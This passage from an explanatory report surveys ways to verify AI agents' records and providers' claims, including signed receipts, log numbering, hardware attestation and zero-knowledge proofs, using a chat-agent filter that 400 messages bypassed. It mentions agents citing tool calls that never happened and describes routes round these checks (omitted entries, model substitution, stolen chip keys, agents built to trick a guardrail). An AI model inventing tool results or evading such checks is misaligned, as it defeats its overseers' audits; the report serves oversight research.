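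Gaps also occur without dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding program, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, so its records for 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls the model had made. Careful reading does not reliably reveal such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place each, one AI examiner flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

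A signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever holds the key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for each tool call and compares the model's answer with the receipts. On a benchmark of 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system caught 94.2 per cent of references to tool calls that never happened, and took under 15 milliseconds per answer. It works because the model doesn't have the signing key. The operator does, so the receipts can reveal results invented by the model but not results invented by the operator.

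### Finding the missing entries

| Remedy | What it would reveal about September | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | 400 missing numbers, if the agent numbers messages before filtering | Messages that never get a number |
| Outside witnesses | Nothing | Events the operator never logged |
| Matching with another company's records | 400 deliveries with no filter decision | Messages sent by a route that company doesn't handle |
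| Receipts signed by the receiving service | The same 400, with signed proof of each delivery | Messages to services that issue no receipts |

If the filter assigned the sequence numbers, it could omit messages and still produce a log that runs from 1 to 1,999,600 without a gap. The agent therefore has to number each message before passing it on. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, places independent recorders at five points, including calls to models and to tools, and numbers each channel separately. An omission leaves a gap in the numbers, but only on channels that have a recorder.

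Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated the loss of records from recorded agent sessions. When records went missing independently of one another, a 95 per cent interval based on gaps in the record numbering contained the true number of actions in 94.4 per cent of trials. When one action in twenty bypassed the numbering, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. When records disappeared in blocks of twelve, the interval never contained the true number. Part of the difficulty is that losing the end of a sequence leaves no gap, so an operator should also publish the last number it used each day.

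A witness is an outside organisation that signs each new root after checking, using only hashes, that it is consistent with the last one. Laurie and colleagues warn that without witnesses, a log's operator can show different versions to different people. For example, it could give its auditor a root that covers an embarrassing entry and its insurer one that doesn't. Signed receipts also help to expose this, because a retailer's receipt is evidence against the operator if the operator can't produce a matching inclusion proof.

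An auditor who compares the log with another company's records should match individual messages as well as totals, because 400 missing decisions and 400 duplicates would leave the total at two million. Matching in both directions also helps, because a delivery with no logged decision means that a message skipped the filter or its record is missing, while a logged decision with no delivery could be made up or could be for a message the filter blocked.

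Dai and colleagues tested two-way matching by keeping a second record outside the coding programs. They set their rules before the runs, then caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

A second record needs enough detail to show whether the signed log is complete. In an example Zhao constructed, a company's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but its mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The company could determine which only if the server recorded the program that sent each email.

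An auditor may be able to estimate the total number of actions from several incomplete logs. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log recorded 80 per cent of the actions in the first. If it also recorded 80 per cent of all actions, there were 1,000 in total. The two logs together contain 980 different actions, so about 20 are missing from both.

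Theodoro tried a version of this method on a system whose logging software was repeatedly shut down and restarted. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. If those runs count as failures, the result no longer establishes the study's target success rate of 90 per cent. The method can also fail without warning when the logs' losses are related. In one simulation, actions that one log could not record were a fifth more likely to go missing from the others, and the interval contained the true number in only 18.7 per cent of trials. An outage that stopped both of the chat agent's logs at once would be a serious problem.

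### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent contacts should sign the receipt, since neither the agent nor its operator holds that service's key. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has four main steps:

1. The agent presents a signed access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The owner is whoever the agent acts for.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
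3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

In the September example, the chat platform could issue a receipt to the retailer for every message it delivered. The platform couldn't confirm that the filter had run, but the retailer could compare the platform's receipts with the filter's and find any message delivered without a filter decision.

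Sello receipts are small and quick to create and check. Each takes up 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the action. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a public log. Encryption leaves visible which service signed each receipt and the hash of the agent's token, so anyone who obtains the token can find all the receipts issued for it.

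Sello doesn't guarantee a complete set of receipts either. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a dishonest service could sign a false one. A log might also return ten valid receipts when it holds twenty. Owners can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services send receipts to several logs. Figuera suggests having chosen services issue receipts at regular intervals, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap would be suspicious. Nobody has built this yet.

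The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A retailer that pays for its own chat platform is in a better position than most because it can ask for receipts in the contract. It could also ask the platform to reject any message that arrives without a signed filter receipt. Under that rule, the platform would have held back the 400 messages in September. Certificate Transparency relies on similar pressure. If browsers refuse certificates that aren't in a public log, issuers have to log them all.

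### If the system crashes before saving a receipt

An honest operator can also lose entries, because computers often hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. Suppose the filter's server signs a receipt, releases the message and crashes before saving the entry. The customer has the message and the retailer may have the receipt, but the log has no record of either. Beshane points out that a system can't guarantee that evidence will survive a crash if it releases the decision before saving the evidence.

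Each signed receipt from Beshane's prototype therefore shows whether the computer had confirmed that the record was on disk. On an Apple M4 Pro with four threads, waiting for that confirmation on every record cut throughput from 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 141.9 microseconds to 16 milliseconds. Adding threads didn't help, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

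The chat agent sends less than one message a second on average, so it has time to wait, and no customer would notice a 16-millisecond delay. A service with thousands of messages a second would need to save records in groups or split them among several logs. The operator also needs a second copy of the records in case the first disk is lost.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and doesn't answer until it has saved its decision. In 70 runs totalling 155,946 requests, Shaw introduced 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. Every decision that reached a client was in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm records before they were saved to disk. In five runs with crashes, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every hash chain still verified, because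 only the newest entries were missing. Shaw built both the system and the test, and ran everything on one laptop, where each customer's log could accept about 77 entries a second.

When a system saves a decision before sending it, the log can include decisions the client never received. In Shaw's tests, the system saved 287 decisions that never reached the client, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A "pass" in the chat agent's log therefore shows that the filter approved a message, not that the customer received it.

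The operator also has to decide what the agent should do when the system can't save a decision. The agent can stop, or it can continue and write a gap marker, a separate record that an action went ahead without a saved decision. In September, stopping would have meant that the agent sent nothing for nine minutes and customers didn't receive the 400 messages. If the agent had continued with gap markers, customers would have received the messages, but the operator would already have had 400 records contradicting its claim when it made it. The product Shaw tested continues by default, so a buyer that wants the agent to stop should check that the operator has changed that setting.

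## Hardware attestation

The program hash in each of the filter's receipts comes from the operator's own server, which could be running a different program. With hardware attestation, a chip signs a report of which software the server has loaded, using a key the operator doesn't have.

Outsiders can't get the same assurance by studying a system's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested ways of catching companies that secretly replace an advertised AI model with a cheaper one. Statistical tests on the text required many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Tests on the probabilities a model assigns to words failed because the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. The paper recommends hardware attestation instead.

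### How a chip identifies software

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a running program from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, using a key it creates when the program starts and destroys when the program stops. The chip derives its signing key from secrets the manufacturer put in it, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

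As the server starts, each layer of software measures the next one, which means hashing it, before handing over control. The measurements can form a chain like the one in a tamper-evident log. If m0 is a fixed starting value, then

m1 = hash(m0, firmware), m2 = hash(m1, operating system), m3 = hash(m2, filter program)

If an engineer installs filter 4.1 instead of 4.2, m3 changes. It also changes if someone swaps the operating system for one that lets staff log in and read messages.

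An auditor can check the server from a distance in four steps:

1. The auditor sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The server returns a report containing the measurements, the nonce and a new public key that the protected software created when it started. The chip signs the whole report.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurements against the published values for the approved software. The nonce shows that the report is not an old one.
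4. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the data with the public key from the report, so that only the protected software can read it.

For the September claim, an attestation report would be good evidence that the server had loaded filter 4.2, but it would not show that 400 messages never reached the filter.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which a developer runs an agent and an open-source safety filter together inside a TEE. The TEE attaches a signed proof to each message that the filter ran before the agent's response, and any user can check the proof offline without seeing how the agent works. If the chat agent's operator had used this system, the 400 messages would have arrived without valid proofs.

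The same paper warns that a malicious developer could build an agent to trick the filter. The proof would still be valid, because the filter did run. The filter's code also has to be open, so an operator that wants to keep its rules secret would need a trusted examiner to read them privately and publish the hash of the approved version.

### A fingerprint doesn't show that code is good

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that attestation identifies code but does not show that it behaves correctly. Someone still has to read the code or prove properties of it.

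Reading the source code helps only if the reader can connect it to the program that the chip measured. Computers run a compiled version of the source, and compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, for instance because each contains the time of compilation. A reproducible build removes those differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash. Most users will never compile the source themselves, but Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who rebuilds the program and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

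The lowest layers, such as the code inside the processor, are closed source, and nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Users have to trust the maker, but they have some protection because every customer gets the same code and an operator can't alter it to target one victim. A verifier can also reject versions with known faults.

Real services can fall well short of this. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) examines Venice, which resells access to AI models. Bednar wrote a program that encrypts prompts before they leave the user's computer, and confirmed the identity of two protected machines along the route. But the machine that decrypts the prompts builds its code each time it starts, partly from stored files, so the measurement doesn't cover the exact program that runs.

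Open code can also contain unnoticed faults. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that the provider NEAR AI used to run models inside its TEEs. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched customers' requests on one server on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reports that volunteer reviewers had come close to preventing this. In August they pointed out that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, but they missed the two faults that let the attacker use those functions.

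Phala, another provider that relies on TEEs, also had a breach that exposed requests. Miller explains that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, and that proper use of the TEE should have stopped the attack. Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the canary tests. TEE providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, so one removal in three is more than their share of traffic would suggest, but three cases are far too few to show that TEEs make a service less safe.

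Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a single shared component. WhatsApp's AI service had a more thorough review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that before the launch Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues the auditors found, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed, with a published reason for each. A buyer who receives an attestation report should therefore ask who has reviewed the measured code and what they found.

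### Proving that a program can't keep a prompt

Even a careful reviewer can miss a rarely used path through a program. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property every time it runs, under stated assumptions. In December 2026, after providers had broken promises of zero data retention, Kang published two inference programs with proofs about how they handle prompts.

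Verity is a new service that Kang's group designed to be easy to verify. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The group proved that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes back through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. AI models keep intermediate results in memory as they write, and a program that reuses this memory carelessly could let a medical record in one customer's request influence the next customer's answer. The proof rules out this kind of leak, which a search for saved files would miss.

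Bastion, the other program, starts from llama2.c, an existing compact program for running language models. The group proved that the compiled version can't create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, so it doesn't require anyone to disclose the weights.

The proof shows what the program can do, and the attestation shows that the server has loaded that program. Checking both gives a customer much better reason to believe a zero-retention promise than a contract does. But Bastion's proof doesn't cover whatever reads the private channel at the other end. The proven programs are also very small, while commercial software for running models is far larger and changes often, and somebody would have to update the proof for each new version.

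The software that checks attestation reports also needs scrutiny. Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the check could succeed even if the service was running a different model. In others, nothing showed that the processor and the graphics chip (GPU) had worked on the same request.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

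An auditor may want to keep test questions from a developer that wants to keep its weights from the auditor. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides load their secrets into a TEE that neither controls. The procedure has six steps:

1. The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. A new TEE starts from public software and publishes an attestation report with a fresh public key.
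3. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model with that key and loads it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that hidden code in the model or the test can't tamper with anything else, and produces a single overall score.
5. The TEE signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hashes of the test code and questions, and the score. It publishes the statement in a public log.
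6. When a customer later wants to use the model, another TEE fetches that statement, hashes the model that the developer has loaded, and stops if the hashes differ.

The customer checks the second TEE's report before sending a prompt. The response comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the model's score. A developer could not pass the audit with one model and then serve another, and a customer who received a harmful response could show a regulator that it came from the audited model.

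Hardware attestation is weaker when the model is too big for the trusted execution environment (TEE). A developer can have a TEE compress the model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The auditor then tests the small version, but the developer deploys the large one and relies on the small one's score. In the researchers' tests, the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge exam and the full model scored 58.9 per cent, although another setting also differed between the two. Their rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. A regulator would need evidence that the two versions also score similarly on whatever the audit measures.

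The prototype used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter. It ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
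| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for four ordinary cores without the enclave. Inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the difference came from not using a GPU, since the enclave only slightly more than doubled the cost of inference on the same four cores.

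### What protection costs on a GPU

Newer Nvidia chips, starting with the H100, can run inside a TEE, so the 2025 costs look out of date. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 per cent, which would raise the GPU's cost from 12 cents to less than 13. They took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and didn't measure it themselves.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) disagrees, calling it impractical to run all of a large model's work inside TEEs because of memory limits and lost speed. The disagreement may be mostly about model size. A model that fits on one GPU rarely has to send data outside the protected chip, but the largest models need many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and all of those connections need protection too. Trask and colleagues treat such clusters as future work. The cost of the hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle for a customer-service agent with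 a small model and a simple filter.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

Preparing and approving an evaluation may take longer than running it. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested a joint evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent preparing the evaluation and getting both sides to approve it.

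The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot therefore missed its central goal of protecting two organisations' confidential material at once.

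In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that used real confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's Gemini Flash Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

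In this kind of test, each side may have secret code and secret data, and hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the TEE. The plan was to let hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit the list turned out to be too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code it could not inspect.

Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. The test probably protected AVERI's questions well from leaking into training data by accident, but it would have protected them much less if Google had set out to read them.

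An auditor could test a chat agent's filter on 500 invented messages inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The operator would learn the filter's score without seeing the messages.

### What companies offer

Customers of large AI companies usually can't get hardware attestation yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and judged TEE attestation "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but needs about two or three years of integration. According to company documentation that Ansari checked as of 22 May 2026, Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but didn't offer attestation with their services for ready-made models. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no service with attestation, although Anthropic had published a design for one with the security firm Pattern Labs. Ansari concludes that product decisions, not missing technology,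 are holding attestation back. By November, according to Miller, OpenAI was testing private inference.

Apple has offered a version of hardware attestation to ordinary users since 2024 through Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurement of every production build in a transparency log, and the phone won't send data to a server whose measurement isn't there. Researchers can run the software on their own computers to study it. The automatic check is valuable because few users would read an attestation report themselves. But Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and writes the software, so users depend heavily on one company.

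Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. The service combines protected Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). A Cohere director said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't establish whether the system verifies each request or only checks the machine when it starts. At launch, Cohere had not yet released the full software for outside audit, though it planned to. Until it does, customers can confirm that a server runs the software Cohere registered with Intel, but they can't read that software to see whether it keeps a log.

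The chat agent's operator could already run its own filter in a rented TEE. But if it gets its model from a company that offers no attestation, the operator can't use this method to prove anything about what happens to a prompt after the prompt leaves the filter.

### When the operator owns the machine

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. When an outsider uses a TEE to check an operator's claim, that company may be the operator itself, which then has the server in its own building and unlimited time to tamper with the server.

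In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a report that described an ordinary, unprotected machine as secure, and the signature would pass every check. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a September 2026 attack that also involves someone who controls the server and has physical access to its hardware.

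Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their TEEs guarantee, so a customer can't assume an update will stop them. Trail of Bits also lists physical security among the wider problems that its WhatsApp audit raised. An attestation report is therefore weaker evidence when the operator keeps the server in its own office than when another company guards it.

An attestation report doesn't usually show where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. A user can check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one, because the check covers the software and not the machine's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for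 WhatsApp was among those affected.

One remedy is to prove who houses the machine. Rezabek and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which users trust a cloud company to guard the hardware and issue honest certificates, but not to see the data. Google's cloud already signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its machines. If the chat agent's operator could show that its filter ran in a Google data centre, the operator's engineers would be unable to open the server and would need help from someone at Google to fake a report.

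Meta has added a public list of the machines that may handle WhatsApp's requests, which makes it harder to pass off an unknown machine as one of Meta's. An operator that insists on using its own building could let an auditor inspect and seal the servers, but the seals only help if someone checks them later.

Users also have to trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit separately on several makers' TEEs, so that a false result would go undetected only if every TEE produced it. But each TEE then holds a copy of the model and the test, so breaking any one of them is enough to leak both. That risk would be reasonable when checking a filter whose code is already public, but not when checking a model worth billions of dollars.

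Physical attacks matter more when the operator has more to gain from them. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs the AI system itself and has the resources to attack its own hardware. An operator that wanted to hide 400 unfiltered messages would have little reason to attack its hardware, because it could send them by a route that avoids the protected server. An insurer should therefore match the filter's proofs with the chat platform's list of delivered messages before it worries about stolen chip keys.

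## Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator computes a proof that a program gave a certain result, and an outsider checks it without seeing the program's secret parts. The proof relies on mathematics instead of a secret inside the operator's hardware, so it isn't vulnerable to a stolen chip key, which can make a false attestation report look genuine. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the program.

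Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, define a zero-knowledge proof as a way for a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier.
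- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

### A proof with small numbers

Suppose the operator wants to show an auditor that it holds a secret key w without revealing w. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by 23. The operator publishes y = 2^w. If w is 7, then 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, so y = 13. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so both sides can subtract 11 from any exponent of 11 or more.

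Each round of the proof has three steps:

1. The operator picks a random r from 0 to 10, say 5, and sends a = 2^5, which leaves 9.
2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the operator reveals r, and the auditor checks that 2^r = a. On tails, the operator reveals s = r + w, which is 12, or 1 after subtracting 11. The auditor checks that 2^s = a × y. Here 2^1 is 2, and 9 × 13 is 117, which also leaves 2.

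An operator that knows w passes whichever way the coin lands, so the proof is complete. An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not both, because anyone with both answers could subtract one from the other to get w. It therefore fails half the time, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million, which makes the proof sound. The auditor learns nothing about w, because r is random and adding w to it gives another random number.

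With numbers this small, anyone could find w by trying all 11 exponents. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find w.

The auditor has to be present to toss the coin. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this requirement by replacing the coin tosses with a hash of the prover's own messages, which the prover can't predict until it has fixed those messages. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time, so an auditor, an insurer and a regulator can all use it.

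### Turning a model into a statement

An AI model's work is mostly multiplication and addition. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to be proved as

C(x, w) = y

where x is the public input, y is the public output, w is the secret and C is a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications. For a model, w is the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to them, then runs the model, and finally proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and turn x into y.

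An artificial neuron with secret weights 3 and −2 and inputs 4 and 5 computes 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 2. Many networks then replace any negative result with zero, a step that addition and multiplication can't easily express. The prover handles this step with a lookup, showing that the input-output pair (2, 2) appears in a table of permitted pairs. A large model repeats steps like these billions of times for each token.

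The verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. The prover encodes its record of the whole calculation as a polynomial and commits to it, and the verifier checks the polynomial at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks a point at random from 2^128 possibilities, a false record has less than one chance in 10^32 of agreeing with the correct one there. Cryptographers call a short, non-interactive proof of this kind a zkSNARK.

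### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, a zkSNARK system for large models. It is meant to let users check that a reply came from the model the provider named, not one substituted by a routing service or an attacker. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others, and released the code. In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

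The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Its weights are public, so the test put no secrets at risk. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, report these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | 111 tokens a second, for 24 requests at once |
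| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Download for each user | 6.5 MB once, plus each proof |

According to Razzaq, proving a batch of 24 requests at 111 tokens a second takes almost four minutes, so a user doesn't get a proof within seconds. A request proved alone is processed at 17.41 tokens a second, so a full 1,024 tokens take about 59 seconds. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens a second but was unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

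Much of the speed comes from the model's design. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the prover's work depends on the smaller number. FlashProve also starts after the model has finished its reply, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time. It keeps the weights in ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU in pieces, so one GPU is enough.

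According to Constantin, researchers had proved Maverick's output only once before, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved complete replies from two other models, GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3 at 86. Checking those proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds, so DeepProve is slower than FlashProve at proving but faster at verifying.

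### What one FlashProve proof covers

Each proof covers one request and establishes that the committed weights produced the output tokens from the prompt. It does not show which machine ran the model, whether the reply reached the customer, or whether the provider kept a copy.

FlashProve limits each request's context to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The chat agent's context would have to include the operator's instructions, any order records the agent had looked up, the customer's question and the answer. Many real chats would be too long. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a system with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which the company Attestable announced in August 2026. Attestable calls its speed measurements alpha results.

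Proof systems also restrict the number format because they work with whole numbers. The tests used a version of Maverick that stores each weight in four bits, while the ordinary inference in the cost comparison used eight-bit numbers. Two versions that round differently can give different answers to the same prompt, so a provider has to serve customers the version it committed to. A safety test of the eight-bit version wouldn't automatically apply to the four-bit one.

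The last complication is decoding, the process by which the software chooses each token. A model produces a probability for every possible next token. If the software always takes the most likely one, the weights and the prompt determine the whole reply. If it chooses at random, the same weights and prompt can produce many different replies, and a provider could run the model repeatedly and send the reply it liked best. To prevent this, the statement being proved has to specify the decoding rule, and the provider has to fix the random numbers in advance. A buyer should ask whether a proof covers both.

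Razzaq lists regulators among the possible users, since they could check that a provider serves only approved models. A regulator could check this for every reply that came with a proof. But a provider could still run an unapproved model for other work without producing proofs, so the regulator would also need to know how much computing power the provider had.

### Cheaper methods that check samples

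The provider could prove only some of its replies. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a framework by Guo and colleagues that produces a full proof for a random sample of requests and commits the rest to a hash chain. If each proof took as much GPU time as FlashProve's, proving one request in a thousand would add less than a tenth of the GPU time of ordinary inference, compared with at least 70 times for proving every request.

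With two million messages, that sample would contain about 2,000 proofs. If a cheaper model had secretly answered 1 per cent of the messages, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it had answered only 400, the chance of including one would be about one in three. The provider must commit to all the requests before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, and the verifier should count a refusal to prove one as a failure.

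*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes checking samples within a single computation. The provider records the intermediate numbers the model calculates and commits to all of them with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the numbers along those paths. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the proofs are moderately larger.

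The verifier gives up some certainty in exchange, because checking a few random paths may miss a substitution, whereas a zkSNARK makes a false proof practically impossible. The method also depends on the statistical observation that models that behave differently produce clearly different intermediate numbers. Anchuri and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and for Llama-2-7B. They also tried to forge convincing numbers in three ways and failed each time, though somebody may still find a better forgery.

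Repeated checks make up for part of the loss. Suppose each check has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a substitution. A provider that cheats on every reply has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught within 60 checks, but one that cheats only on the single reply that matters has a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it. A penalty can discourage even a single substitution. If each substitution saves the provider one cent and the verifier checks every reply, the penalty must exceed 20 cents to make cheating unprofitable.

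Opening the numbers may also reveal protected content. Values near the input can carry information about the prompt, and a verifier that recalculates a step needs the weights involved or some other proof about them. Even if the weights are withheld, each opening of a neuron's inputs and output gives an equation about its weights, and 4,096 suitable openings would be enough to solve for all the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs. To keep a model secret, an operator using this method would need to limit the number of openings or show them only to a trusted examiner.

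Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers that run the same model. If their answers differ, a referee finds the step where the disagreement began by repeatedly halving the range of possible steps, then checks only that step. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. At least one server has to be honest, and both need the weights, so this version suits open models better than secret ones.

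### Zero-knowledge proofs in an audit

An auditor also needs a way to request proofs and connect them to the right model and data. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework, ZKMLOps, to do this. First, a software architect and an engineer write down the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the item to examine and the proof system to use. The stage may be data preparation, training and testing, individual outputs, or monitoring in use.

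They then choose a proof system by looking for five properties: 

- it needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier
- it has a transparent setup, which doesn't depend on anyone keeping or destroying a secret
- it uses standard formats for describing a computation
- its proofs are short and quick to check
- it should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

The software keeps the audit's logic separate from the proof systems, so the company can replace a proof system without rebuilding the rest. One component stores the models, data and proofs. Another tracks each audit's progress and starts the next step when its files are ready. The example application is a financial-risk model. An auditor may want proof that the approved model produced a given result from approved data, but still has to decide whether that result meets the legal requirements.

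Scaramuzza and colleagues tested the framework with two proof systems on models of tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, an image model, in a range of sizes. The framework itself added a stable amount of time, which became negligible as the computations grew, so almost all the delay in a large audit comes from the proof. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are appropriate when an auditor asks for evidence on particular results, and that less computationally demanding methods are better for a continuous stream of results.

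Priveri hides test inputs at random positions among the real ones to detect a substituted model. It took 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B. But it gives only probabilistic evidence, and it divides the work among several parties that must not collude.

### What the operator could prove about its filter

The receipt for each of the chat agent's messages contains hash(r, message), a commitment to the text. The operator could prove the following statement about one receipt:

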